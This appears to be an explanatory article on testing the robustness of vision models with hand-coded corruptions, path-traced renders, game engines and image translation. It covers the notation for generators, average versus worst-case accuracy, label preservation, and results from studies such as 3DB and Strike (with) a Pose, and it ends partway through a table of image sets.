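# Testing vision models with rendered, simulated and translated images: how the generators compare and what chaining them covers

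## Natural changes to an image and how a test uses them

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the main object or the position of every pedestrian. Robustness tests measure whether the answer stays correct when conditions change, such as when fog comes in, the light drops or the camera moves. Photographing every scene under every condition is slow and expensive, and testers can't control the weather. They often make the changed images by computer instead, using software that renders 3D scenes or neural networks that alter photographs. The value of such a test depends on which images these tools can produce, and on whether the correct answer for the original image is still correct for the changed one.

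### Two ways to change a road sign

A photograph of a stop sign on a clear day, at 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. Shifting every number by a little, say at most 8, leaves the image looking much the same to a person, but a well-chosen set of shifts can make a classifier (a model that picks one label for the whole image) give the wrong label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They call the change norm-bounded because its norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers, stays under a fixed limit.

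Snow turns dark tarmac white and fades the red of a stop sign, changing many of the pixel values in a picture by 100 or more. The snowy picture is far from the sunny one in pixels, but it still shows a stop sign and a driver still has to stop. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) start from this contrast in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, with one sign in sun and in snow. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a slight rotation also looks harmless but can be large in a pixel norm.

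Training a classifier to withstand small pixel changes does not reliably make it robust to snow. Robey and colleagues tested this on CURE-TSR, a set of road-sign images with snow levels from 0 (none) to 5 (a full blizzard). They trained one classifier normally and another with adversarial training, which uses worst-case pixel changes during learning. Both had labelled images from levels 0 and 2. At level 5, the normally trained classifier identified 60.9% of the signs correctly and the adversarially trained one 61.8%. Adversarial training helped more in haze, where it raised accuracy at the highest level from 47.5% to 53.4%. The two kinds of robustness therefore seem to be partly related, but a test of one cannot replace a test of the other.

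### The generator and the images it can reach

To test against snow, one needs a procedure that adds it. Write this procedure as G(x, δ): it takes an image x and a setting δ, and returns a changed image. Robey and colleagues call G a model of natural variation; "generator" is shorter. The setting δ is the nuisance parameter, which fixes how much snow falls or what kind. Δ is the range of settings that the test allows. Together they determine the reachable set, all the images that the generator can make from one starting image:

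B(x) = { G(x, δ) : δ ∈ Δ }

The small pixel change is a special case. Let G(x, δ) = x + δ, and let Δ contain every δ whose norm is at most some small ε. Then δ has one entry for each number in the image, and B(x) is a small ball around x. Natural changes usually need far fewer entries. For a rotation, δ is a single angle. For a new background colour behind a handwritten digit, δ is the colour's red, green and blue values. For snow or fog on ordinary photographs, Robey and colleagues used eight numbers for δ and a neural network as G.

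B(x) is therefore a thin sheet in a space of 150,528 dimensions. It can extend far from the original photograph, but only in a few directions, which makes it practical to search. However, the test can't find failures on images outside the sheet. If G can only produce a dusting of snow, for example, good results don't show that the model can handle a blizzard.

The choice of Δ deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A 30-degree limit on rotation is easy to interpret, but the eight numbers that control a learned snow generator have no unit. Robey and colleagues let each number vary over a fixed interval, a choice they describe as not fundamental. "Every setting in Δ" then means every setting within those intervals, which nobody has matched to real snowfall.

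### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

For a given generator and range, a tester can report either average or worst-case accuracy. Average accuracy is the share of right answers over all test images and settings, with δ drawn from some distribution over Δ. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right at every δ in Δ.

Some definitions use a third number. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the worst case as a minimum over δ of the accuracy on the whole test set, so the same setting applies to every image. Robey and colleagues maximise the model's loss (its training penalty for a wrong answer) separately for each image. The two methods can give greatly different results.

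Suppose a test has 100 photographs of signs and five snow settings, which makes 500 generated images, and the classifier gets 400 of them right. Average accuracy is 80%. The other two numbers depend on where the 100 errors fall:

| Where the errors fall | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the worst single setting | Accuracy with each photograph at its own worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 20 photographs fail at all five settings | 80% | 80% | 80% |
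| A different 20 photographs fail at each setting | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| All 100 photographs fail at one setting | 80% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the classifier's accuracy is 80% at every snow depth, yet each sign has at least one depth at which the classifier misreads it.

Measured gaps are nearly as wide. Engstrom and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width or height. Their classifier scored 76% on the untouched images and 63% on images with random rotations and shifts. When they tried 775 combinations of angle and shift for each image and kept the worst, it scored 31%. More recent models have the same trouble with 3D pose. In *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024), Ruan, Liu and colleagues turned, moved and resized the main object in 300 photographs. OpenCLIP, a model that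 matches images to text, fell from 98.0% to 62.6% on random poses and to 18.0% on the worst poses they found.

A worst-case figure is only as good as the search behind it. On the same ImageNet task, Engstrom and colleagues also searched by following the gradient of the loss, the standard method for small pixel changes. This lowered accuracy only to 63%, no lower than a random setting does, while trying ten random settings per image lowered it to 48%. A reported worst-case accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. A hard search also finds the generator's weaknesses as well as the model's. Ruan and colleagues' search drifted towards distorted shapes and physically impossible scenes, so they had to add a penalty for unnatural images.

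An average over many alterations can hide a large drop caused by one of them. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 133 altered versions of a multiple-choice test. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the mild alterations lowered accuracy by a point or less, while the single worst alteration lowered it by between 26 and 34 points. An average can also be misleading about which model is best. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that varies each condition over a continuous scale, found that for some conditions the ranking of classifiers changes as the strength increases.

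Whether the average or the worst case is the better measure depends on the use. The average estimates how often a deployed model will fail, but only if the test draws each setting about as often as it occurs in the world, and testers rarely know those frequencies. The worst case doesn't require them, but it is very sensitive to where the range Δ ends, because widening the range can only lower it and a single unusual setting can decide the result. A chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers training methods that balance the two.

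### When the right answer stays right

All of these numbers depend on label preservation, the assumption that the correct answer for G(x, δ) is the same as for x or differs from it in a known way. If snow covers the sign completely, a wrong answer is not evidence of a flaw in the classifier. If the network generating the image changes a 30 on the sign to an 80, the test may count a correct answer of 80 as an error.

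Δ therefore needs a limit, and human eyesight is an obvious source for one. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) gave about 2,000 people 200 milliseconds to decide whether an image showed a car. They scored each altered image for visible change, from 0 (no noticeable change, or an improvement) to 1, and looked for the score at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost on ImageNet photographs it was 0.84, so a model should do as well on frosted images up to that score as on clean ones. They also set a second limit, 0.91 for frost, within which a model should keep the answer it gave on the clean image, right or wrong, which can be checked without labels.

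These limits depend on the image set and probably on viewing time. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the first limit for frost was 0.61. A glimpse of 200 milliseconds is also short, and people could presumably cope with more frost if they had longer to look. Models can also exceed the human limit. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, compared models with 19 people on six artificial distortions and found that the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Human tolerance is therefore more useful as a minimum standard for models than as the upper limit of a fair test.

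For a classifier, label preservation usually means that the output should not change. A detector draws a box around each object and names it. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, sort a detector's outputs into invariant ones, which should stay fixed, and equivariant ones, which should change with the image. If a stop sign moves 40 pixels to the left, its box should move with it, but the box's size and the name "stop sign" should stay the same. Noise should not change the box's position, its size or the name, and it should not add or remove any detected objects. When the researchers added imperceptible noise to a street photograph, the detector YOLO v4 relabelled a sign as a traffic light and reported a car it had previously missed. Both changes break the requirement, even though the second is an improvement.

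A tester has to state the change, its range, and what each output should be after the change. The expected output for a sideways shift can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but calculating it for a new camera position requires the 3D layout of the scene, which a photograph does not contain.

### ImageNet-C, the hand-coded baseline

ImageNet-C, the best-known test of this kind, makes its images with short programs rather than a renderer or a neural network. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote 15 programs that damage a photograph, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. They ran each program separately, at five severities, on the ImageNet validation photographs. In the notation above, Δ for each program is the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The reachable set of a photograph therefore has 75 members, ignoring random details such as the shape of each fog cloud.

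For each type of damage, the sum of the model's error rates over the five severities is divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The model's score is the mean of these 15 ratios, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, scored 76.7.

ImageNet-C is cheap, repeatable and open to anyone, so it is a sensible baseline for more elaborate generators, but its weaknesses are reasons to build them. Its fog is a random texture over a flat picture, so a distant truck is no hazier than a near one. Its programs cannot change the position of the camera or the sun. Severity levels are also not comparable across types of damage. Saxena and colleagues, who reused many of the same types with their own severity levels, found that the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while the most severe darkening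 lowered them by only 1.6. At the highest severity, an image may no longer show what its label describes. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of methods for steering a model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Li and colleagues found that scores on the benchmark were levelling off, and that the web-scale image collections used for training already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so a good score may only reflect training on similar images.

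The benchmark runs each program separately, so it also has no deliberate combinations, such as fog with motion blur. It therefore scores close to zero on t-way coverage, the share of all combinations of t factors that a test suite contains. It does have one accidental combination, because the files are lightly compressed JPEGs and every noisy image is therefore slightly compressed too.

### Three families of generator

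More capable generators differ first of all in what they start from.

A physically based renderer reads a file that lists a scene's shapes, materials, lights and camera, then computes the image by simulating how light travels through the scene. Here δ is an entry in the file, such as the height of the sun in degrees. The correct answer, including box positions, comes from the same file. Ruan and colleagues object to simulator-based pose tests because somebody has to build the scene first, and they also find the tests' images insufficiently realistic.

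Game engines draw interactive 3D scenes in real time, using approximations to the physics of light. Because the scene responds to actions, a test can be closed-loop, meaning that the model's outputs change the simulated world and therefore the next image it receives. For example, a car that brakes late gets a different view from one that brakes early. Robot-control models also affect the images they receive next. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested such models under changes to the camera, lighting, background, object layout and robot's starting state. The models performed worst with a new camera viewpoint or a new starting state.

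The third family starts from an existing photograph and alters it with a neural network. Image-to-image translation maps pictures from one domain to another, such as clear weather to snow, and can learn to do so from unpaired photographs, which don't have to show the same street in both conditions. Diffusion editing changes a picture with a model that generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by text, a mask or a depth map. Both methods start with real texture and clutter, which a scene file has to imitate. But the network has no file recording where a sign is or what it means, so each image has to be checked to confirm that its label still applies. The output is again an ordinary image, which a second generator can take as its input.

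## Physically based rendering

Physically based rendering usually uses path tracing, which estimates how much light each visible point sends towards the camera by following light along random paths. Many of the tests below use Cycles, the path tracer in Blender, a free 3D program.

### From a scene file to an image

The geometry in a scene file is mostly meshes, which are lists of triangles that make up the surfaces. Each surface has a material, which determines how it reflects light. The lights have positions, colours and strengths, and the camera has a position, a direction and a lens.

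For each pixel, the renderer sends a ray from the camera out into the scene, against the direction in which light would travel, and finds the first surface that the ray meets. The pixel's colour depends on the light leaving that point towards the camera, which the rendering equation gives. Peters, in *Path tracing, part 2 of 2*, a set of lecture slides, labels its terms. With p for the point on the surface, it is:

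Lₒ(p, ωₒ) = Lₑ(p, ωₒ) + ∫ L(p, ωᵢ) ρ(p, ωᵢ, ωₒ) (n · ωᵢ) dωᵢ

- Lₒ(p, ωₒ) is the light that leaves p in direction ωₒ, here towards the camera.
- Lₑ(p, ωₒ) is the light that p emits itself, which is zero unless p is on a lamp or another glowing surface.
- L(p, ωᵢ) is the light that arrives at p from direction ωᵢ.
- ρ(p, ωᵢ, ωₒ) describes the material. It fixes how strongly light from ωᵢ reflects towards ωₒ. For chalk it is the same for every pair of directions, and for polished steel it is close to zero except near the mirror angle.
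- n · ωᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the line perpendicular to the surface. Light at a grazing angle spreads over a larger area, so it adds less.
- The integral adds up the contributions from every direction above the surface.

L is hard to compute because the light arriving at p left some other surface, so the renderer has to apply the same equation there, and then again at the surfaces that lit that one. In *13.1 The Light Transport Equation*, a standard textbook treats a case simple enough to solve by hand, the inside of a glowing, matte sphere where every point is alike. If each point emits 1 unit of light and reflects half of what it receives, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which is 2. The first term is emitted light, the second is light that has bounced once, and the third is light that has bounced twice. A renderer that stopped after three bounces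 would get 1.875 and make the image about 6% too dark.

Ordinary scenes have no such neat sum, so a path tracer estimates the integral by sampling. At p it picks a random direction, follows a ray to the next surface, picks another direction there, and continues until it ends the path. A single path is a very poor estimate, because it may or may not happen to reach a lamp. The renderer therefore averages N of them:

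Lₒ ≈ Lₑ + (1/N) Σ L(p, ωⱼ) ρ(p, ωⱼ, ωₒ) (n · ωⱼ) / q(ωⱼ)

Here q(ωⱼ) is the probability density with which the renderer picks direction ωⱼ. Dividing by it keeps frequently picked directions from counting too much. The choice of q doesn't change the value that the average approaches, but it strongly affects the noise. As the same textbook explains in *13.2 Path Tracing*, joining randomly chosen points in the scene works badly for glossy surfaces, because almost none of the resulting paths carry much light. A renderer can avoid this by building each path outwards from the camera and choosing each new direction based on the material at that point.

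The noise shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many paths. Wang, Xue and Gao (2025) report that *InfiniBench*, a program that generates test rooms for vision-language models, takes about five minutes to render a frame at 8,192 samples per pixel. They cut the number to 32 (their listed settings have 128) and applied a denoiser, a filter that smooths away speckle. The frames looked nearly identical, with some fine textures slightly blurred. Before denoising, the noise at 32 samples would be 16 times as strong as at 8,192, so the filter has to remove a lot of it. Leftover speckle and smoothed texture could both affect a model's answers; ImageNet-C exists because classifiers are sensitive to noise and blur. A tester can check for this with little extra computation by rendering some scenes twice with different random numbers, and a few at a much higher sample count,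 and seeing whether the answers change.

The equation is also incomplete. According to notes from KAIST, a South Korean university, it leaves out light that passes through a material and light that enters a surface and comes out elsewhere, as in skin or wax. Renderers add terms for these and for light scattering in fog.

### What the scene file controls

Some factors are numbers in the scene file. An object's pose is six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. A lens has a focal length, an aperture and a focus distance. *Thinking in Blender* (2026) lists a lamp's type, position, direction, energy, colour, size and softness among the settings its software adjusts. A tester can turn a lamp by exactly ten degrees and change nothing else, which is nearly impossible on a real street.

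The positions used to render a scene can also be used to compute the correct answers, so nobody has to label the images. In *Spatial-Zero* (2026), a model writes a Blender program for each scene, and Cycles renders four views at 64 samples per pixel. A fixed program then computes the answer to each spatial question from the object and camera positions, and checks that only one answer option is correct.

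Weather, clutter and rare objects take modelling work. Rain needs drops, wet tarmac, spray and a darker sky, and somebody has to build each of them and make them consistent. Clutter needs a program that can fill a room without making objects overlap. Wang and colleagues compared several such programs on crowded rooms. LayoutGPT, which has a language model place the furniture directly, came close to the number of objects requested but left 13.5 pairs of objects overlapping. Infinigen, which follows hand-written rules, left almost no overlaps, but its score for matching the request fell from 0.92 in sparse rooms to 0.64 in crowded ones. Their own program improves on both, partly by moving a table and its chairs as one unit.

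Rendering a rare object requires a 3D model of it, and many of the available models are poor. In *Is This 3D Asset Usable?* (2026), expert 3D researchers judged 368 of 1,234 models to be bad. The existing automatic filter Objaverse++ accepted 62 of the bad models and rejected 621 of the 866 good ones. The paper's own filter accepted 43 bad models and 731 good ones, so about one in 18 accepted models was still bad. Software may also do some of the building. In *Thinking in Blender*, a vision-language model rebuilds a photograph as a Blender scene, starting with the shapes, then adding materials and then lighting. But one photograph doesn't show the backs of objects, so the backs in the scene are guesses, and a test that rotates an object would depend on them.

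### 3DB and its search for failures

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of control into a general testing tool. The user supplies 3D models of objects, environments, a vision model to test and a list of "controls", each of which varies one factor. Rendered controls change the scene before Blender computes the image, for example by turning the object or replacing its surface. Post-processor controls, which include the ImageNet-C corruptions, alter the finished image. Using both kinds together makes a short chain of two generators.

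A search policy then determines which combinations to render. The simplest is a grid, which includes every combination of the controls' listed values. Five controls with ten values each give 100,000 images. A complex environment took about 15 seconds per image, so rendering that grid one image at a time would take over 17 days. Leclerc and colleagues spread the work over many processors and reached about 100 images a second, which would cut the time to about 17 minutes.

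The experiments tested a ResNet-18, a small classifier that scores 69.8% on ImageNet, on 3D models from 16 ImageNet classes. The classifier is now outdated, but the experiments are still good examples of what a renderer makes possible.

For the background study, they placed the objects in 20 environments, in random poses and sizes. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. They then put a coffee mug in 408 environments. Accuracy was highest with skies, fields and mountains and lowest with interiors and cities, even though mugs are usually found indoors. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so visual clutter seems to affect accuracy more here than familiar context does.

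The texture study wrapped household objects in animal skins. On images the classifier had got right with the original surface, the new surface reduced accuracy by 90 to 95%, and the classifier's answers usually matched the skin rather than the object. Earlier researchers had found this bias towards texture by blending pairs of photographs, which produces strange-looking pictures. In the rendered images, the object keeps its exact shape and only ρ changes.

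In the mug-liquid study, Leclerc and colleagues first mapped accuracy over the mug's surface and found that it was lower when the inside was visible. They suspected that the classifier relied on coffee, since mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain it. To test this, they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and ran it over a grid of viewpoints that showed the inside. The prediction stayed the same across all the liquids at only 20.7% of viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. Adding water shifted its predictions towards "bucket" and "cup", and adding milk towards "pill bottle". According to the paper, one author got from the hypothesis to the result in less than a day.

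The mug was an odd choice for such close study because the classifier recognised it only 13.4% of the time in an easy pose on a plain white background, against 42% for ImageNet's own photographs of mugs. Many of the changed predictions may therefore have gone from one wrong answer to another. The liquid clearly affects the output, but the experiment is weaker evidence that a classifier which normally recognises mugs would stop recognising them without the coffee.

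In the most important result for combined tests, Leclerc and colleagues varied the zoom and background of an orange together and averaged accuracy over poses. The classifier was generally very accurate at a zoom factor of two, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain environment. This is an interaction, an effect of two factors together that their separate effects do not predict. A tester who tried every zoom level on one background, and then every background at one zoom level, would find the failure only if they happened to choose that background or that zoom as the fixed value.

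It is a single example, and Leclerc and colleagues don't count how often such pairs occur. It is also unclear which two factors interact. Their environments are panoramic photographs that supply both the scenery and the light, so replacing the grey pier with the mountain also changes the sun, the shadows and the colour of the light. The orange may fail because of the late-afternoon light. A renderer could separate the effects of light and scenery by lighting the object with one panorama and showing another behind it.

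### Rebuilding the scenes in a real room

To test whether the failures also occurred in photographs, Leclerc and colleagues modelled a studio room in Blender and collected real objects that matched their 3D models. For each object they chose ten rendered scenes, five that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had got wrong. They then rebuilt each scene in the real studio, using a phone app that laid the render over the live camera picture to help them line the object up. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the render or wrong on both.

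This agreement is well above chance. With five right and five wrong renders per object, agreement would average 50% if the real results were unrelated to the simulated ones, however good the classifier was. The sampling also suits estimating how likely a scene that fails in the renderer is to fail in the real room. Leclerc and colleagues report that rate for each object, along with the corresponding rate for successes. Each rate is based on five scenes, so a single photograph changes it by 20 percentage points.

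The share of real failures that the renderer would find also depends on how common failures are, so it can't be worked out from the 85% alone. Suppose 85% of rendered failures also fail in the room, 85% of rendered successes also succeed there, and the classifier fails on 100 of 1,000 rendered scenes. Then 85 of those 100 are real failures, but so are 135 of the 900 scenes that looked fine. The renderer would have found 85 of 220 real failures, or 39%. If half the rendered scenes had failed, it would have found 85%. The researchers chose equal numbers of rendered failures and successes, so their result is compatible with either figure.

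The test also varied only the position and orientation of objects, though 3DB can change more than that. It used one room, one phone camera and one classifier. It did not physically recreate scenes such as the mountain with the orange in it or the zebra-skinned teapot. The result therefore supports the pose findings directly, but the others only by analogy.

Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill than for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. The likely reason is that photogrammetry, which builds a 3D model from many photographs, can't recover how metallic or reflective a surface is and tends to record reflections as part of the surface's colour. When the scanned hammer turns, a recorded highlight turns with it instead of shifting across the metal as it would on a real hammer under a lamp. Leclerc and colleagues adjusted the materials by hand to reduce the problem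 and suggest that better tuning might raise agreement, though they did not test this. Path tracing can't correct the error, because it solves the rendering equation for whatever ρ the file contains.

### Strange poses of familiar objects

In an earlier study of pose, *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) turned and moved 3D models of 30 objects found in or near traffic, including a school bus, a fire engine and a park bench. They mainly used a fast renderer built on OpenGL, a standard graphics system, rather than a path tracer. This made the quality of the 3D models even more important, because a classifier's errors on crude ones would prove little.

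The best 30 3D models were selected from about 100 purchased. Each had to look real to a person, and Inception-v3, a Google classifier, had to recognise it confidently in ordinary views. Over 36 such views per object, the classifier's accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet photographs. Among 116 renders paired with matching photographs, most could pass for photographs when shown alone, although differences were visible side by side. On 56 of these pairs, the classifier gave the photograph and the render the same label 71% of the time.

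Inception-v3's median accuracy over the 30 objects was 3.09% when their poses were chosen at random. From a correctly classified pose, the smallest forward or backward tilt that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees. Two other networks also failed on most of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them, and the detector YOLOv3 misclassified 75.5%.

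Because the 3D models were vetted, they are unlikely to explain the low accuracy. The range of poses is a more likely cause. It includes buses that are upside down or far from the camera, whereas the correct answers came mostly at close range. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call classifying an object in any arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The 3.09% is an average over Δ, which is wider than the range of poses found on roads. Limiting the range to poses that vehicles take in traffic and in accidents would give a different number.

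They also ran roughly the reverse of the 3DB room test, starting from real failures. They collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and rendered the same objects in the same poses. When the photograph showed an unusual view, 98.3% of the renders were also misclassified, but that is close to the failure rate of about 97% for random poses. The photographs that looked ordinary are more informative, because the classifier got about 45% of their renders right. The 3D models were easier to recognise than the real objects, so a test that relied on them would have missed those failures.

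Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training images, but the improvement was mostly limited to those objects. The network's error on random poses of them fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, while its error on seven objects held out from training was still 89.2%.

### Following gradients through a renderer

Random search wastes most of its renders. The alternative is to work out which small change of pose or light would hurt the classifier most, make that change, and repeat. This needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the scene settings, which is a product of two parts by the chain rule:

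∂loss/∂δ = ∂loss/∂image × ∂image/∂δ

A neural network supplies the first part, since training uses the same calculation. The renderer has to supply the second, which is how each pixel changes when an object turns slightly or a lamp moves.

The derivative is easy to compute for light on a matte surface, because brightness varies smoothly with n · ωᵢ. Edges are harder, because a standard fast renderer gives each pixel the colour of whichever triangle covers its centre. If the triangle moves a little, the pixel usually stays the same, but its colour jumps when an edge crosses the centre. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so it can't guide the search. A differentiable renderer replaces the jump with a smoother change. The one that Alcorn and colleagues used blends the colour gradually as the edge approaches. They also describe work from the same period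 in which Liu and co-workers used a differentiable renderer to search over the lighting and the object's shape.

The smoothing makes renders less physically accurate. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) notes that differentiable renderers give up much of the physics to provide gradients, and therefore combines them with physically based renderers. Some differentiable renderers keep more of the physics by tracing light paths, and take extra samples along edges to handle the jumps.

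Alcorn and colleagues compared the options on the harder task of finding a pose that makes the classifier give one particular wrong label. Their third method, finite differences, needs no special renderer. It renders the scene with one pose parameter slightly raised and then slightly lowered, and divides the difference in loss by the difference between the two values. There are nine parameters (each angle takes two), so every step of the search requires 18 renders.

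| Search method | Median share of attempts that reached the chosen label |
|---|---|
| Finite differences with the ordinary renderer | 92% |
| Random search | 78% |
| Gradients from the differentiable renderer | 32% |

The last row is not strictly comparable because the two renderers differed in lighting and in how finely they divided surfaces. Still, Alcorn and colleagues found the differentiable renderer's gradients noisy even in separate trials. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that, for two-dimensional rotations, following the gradient did worse than trying a few random angles. With only six or so numbers to search and a fast renderer, the exact gradient may not be worth computing. It becomes much more useful when δ has many components, as when the search repaints an object's whole surface, because finite differences would then need two renders for every painted point.

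### Tests of more recent models

Vision-language models do far better than the classifiers of 2018 and 2021, but the same factors still cause errors. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) showed models one object and asked which of three other pictures contained the same shape, so guessing would score 33%. They rendered the objects in Cycles with realistic materials, lit them with panoramic photographs, and varied orientation, material and background separately and together. They also included 130 real photographs of objects they had painted or coated with sand, spices and other materials.

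| Model | Orientation varied | Material varied | Both varied | Both and background varied | Real photographs, all three varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 93% | 98% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 88% | 74% | 69% | 70% |
| CLIP, by comparing image descriptors | 79% | 91% | 67% | 55% | 78% |
| People | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 100% |

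In a rough check, the effects of orientation and material add on average. Assuming a model would always match two identical pictures, GPT-4o loses 11 points when orientation changes, 4 when material changes and 15 when both change. For o4-mini the combined loss also equals the sum of the separate losses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet loses slightly less than the sum. Failures like the orange's are still possible, since an average over many objects would hide one bad pairing.

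The last two columns give some evidence about the reality gap. For each of the three chat models, the scores on photographs and renders are within 3 points of each other. CLIP, an older model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, scores 23 points lower on the renders. So the same renders can be a reasonable substitute for photographs when testing one model but not another. The photographs also show different objects from the renders, so a close match between two averages is weaker evidence than the scene-by-scene comparison in the 3DB room.

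Clutter affected scores most in the *InfiniBench* tests, where models answered questions about videos of path-traced rooms. Wang and colleagues added objects irrelevant to the question. When asked for the order in which three objects appeared, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.9% with few irrelevant objects to 56.2% with many, and GPT-5 fell from 47.8% to 26.7%. Their scores for estimating sizes and distances fell by less than 5 points. Camera height also affected GPT-5, which scored 69.1% at counting objects from a camera at 2.5 metres and 55.5% from one at 1 metre, perhaps because the higher camera shows more of the room. Wang and colleagues have released the generator, so anyone can repeat the tests on the successors to both models.

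The software plans a route for the camera around the furniture, so adding objects can also change the viewpoints and the length of the video. Part of the fall seen with more clutter may come from the different route. Keeping the same camera path in the sparse and the crowded room would show how much.

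## Game engines and driving or robot simulators

A game running at 60 frames a second has less than 17 milliseconds to draw each frame, while a path tracer can take minutes. Game engines save time by replacing most of the light simulation with faster estimates. The scene description is much the same as a path tracer's, so a tester can vary most of the factors available in Blender.

### How an engine draws a frame

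The basic method is rasterisation. A rasteriser starts from the surfaces in the scene, whereas a path tracer starts from a pixel and searches for the surface behind it. The rasteriser takes each triangle, calculates where its corners fall on the screen, and finds the pixels whose centres it covers. For every pixel, it stores the distance to the nearest surface found so far and discards any new surface that lies further away. A short program called a shader then computes the pixel's colour from the material and the lights.

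A simple shader replaces the rendering equation's integral over all directions with a short sum over the lamps. This leaves out everything that depends on other objects, including shadows, reflections and light that has bounced off a wall. Engines add each of these with a separate technique.

To draw shadows, the engine first renders the scene from the lamp's position and stores the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel in an image called a shadow map. When it later colours a point, it compares that point's distance from the lamp with the stored one. If the stored distance is shorter, something blocks the light. The map has a limited number of pixels, so shadow edges can be jagged and a thin wire may cast no shadow. A basic shadow map treats the lamp as a single point, which makes every shadow edge sharp, while real shadows soften with distance from the object. Engines usually blur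 the edges to imitate this.

Screen-space reflections reuse the image the engine has just drawn. To render a wet road, the engine traces a reflected ray using the stored depth of each pixel until the ray meets a surface, then copies that pixel's colour. It can only reflect what is visible in that image, so a traffic light just above the frame is missing from the reflection on the road.

Bounced light can be baked, which means computed in advance with ray tracing and applied to the surfaces. Baked light looks realistic as long as nothing moves, but if a tester moves a sofa, the sofa's shadow stays where it was.

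Newer engines also trace a few real rays per pixel, which can recover reflections of objects outside the frame. Using so few rays produces noise, so the engine averages over recent frames and applies a denoiser. After a sudden change, such as a lamp going out, the old light can linger for several frames. A tester who changes the scene and saves the next frame may record a mixture of the old and new conditions.

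Shadow edges, reflections, bounced light, glass and fog are therefore approximate, but object positions, shapes and occlusion are about as accurate as in a path tracer. The approximations matter less for a test of pose or layout than for a test of low sun on a wet road.

### How rendering quality changes the score

Mousavi, Khanal and Estrada (2020), in *AI Playground*, measured the effect of drawing quality directly. They photographed virtual living rooms in Unreal Engine 4 from the same camera positions at high and low quality, then trained networks on three tasks. Segmentation labels every pixel with an object class, depth estimation predicts its distance, and surface-normal estimation predicts which way the surface faces. These are the results for one room in daylight:

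| Task and measure | High quality in training and test | Low quality in training and test | Low in training, high in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation: overlap with the correct regions | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Depth: share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Surface normals: share of pixels within 11.5° | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

Mousavi and colleagues conclude that segmentation is very sensitive to quality, and that surface normal and depth estimation are much less so. The conclusion about surface normals holds only when the training and test images have the same quality. When the quality differs, accuracy falls from 89% to 3%. This mismatch is closer to a robustness test, where a model trained on photographs is tested on an engine's images for the first time. Depth estimation held up in both comparisons, perhaps because those networks started from weights trained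 on real photographs, while the networks for the other tasks were trained from scratch.

The low setting reduced texture resolution, reflections, shadows and image resolution together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Mousavi and colleagues suspect that blurred borders caused much of the segmentation loss. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether crude shadows or missing reflections mislead a model.

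### Large image sets with controlled factors

Fast rendering makes very large image sets practical. Researchers at Meta and the Mila institute built *PUG* (2023), a family of image sets, in Unreal Engine 5. Each 512 by 512 pixel image took about a second to render, much slower than in a game, because they chose high-quality settings. At that rate, one graphics processor would render seven million images in 81 days. *InfiniBench* needed five minutes a frame before its sample count was cut, and at that speed the same job would take about 67 years.

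*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset, made with ThreeDWorld, a simulation platform based on the Unity game engine. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) uses images of 3D models placed in front of photographs. In describing these images, the paper does not name the software that drew the objects.

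| Image set | Software | Images | How the factors vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG: Animals | Unreal Engine 5 | 215,040 | Jointly: every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles |
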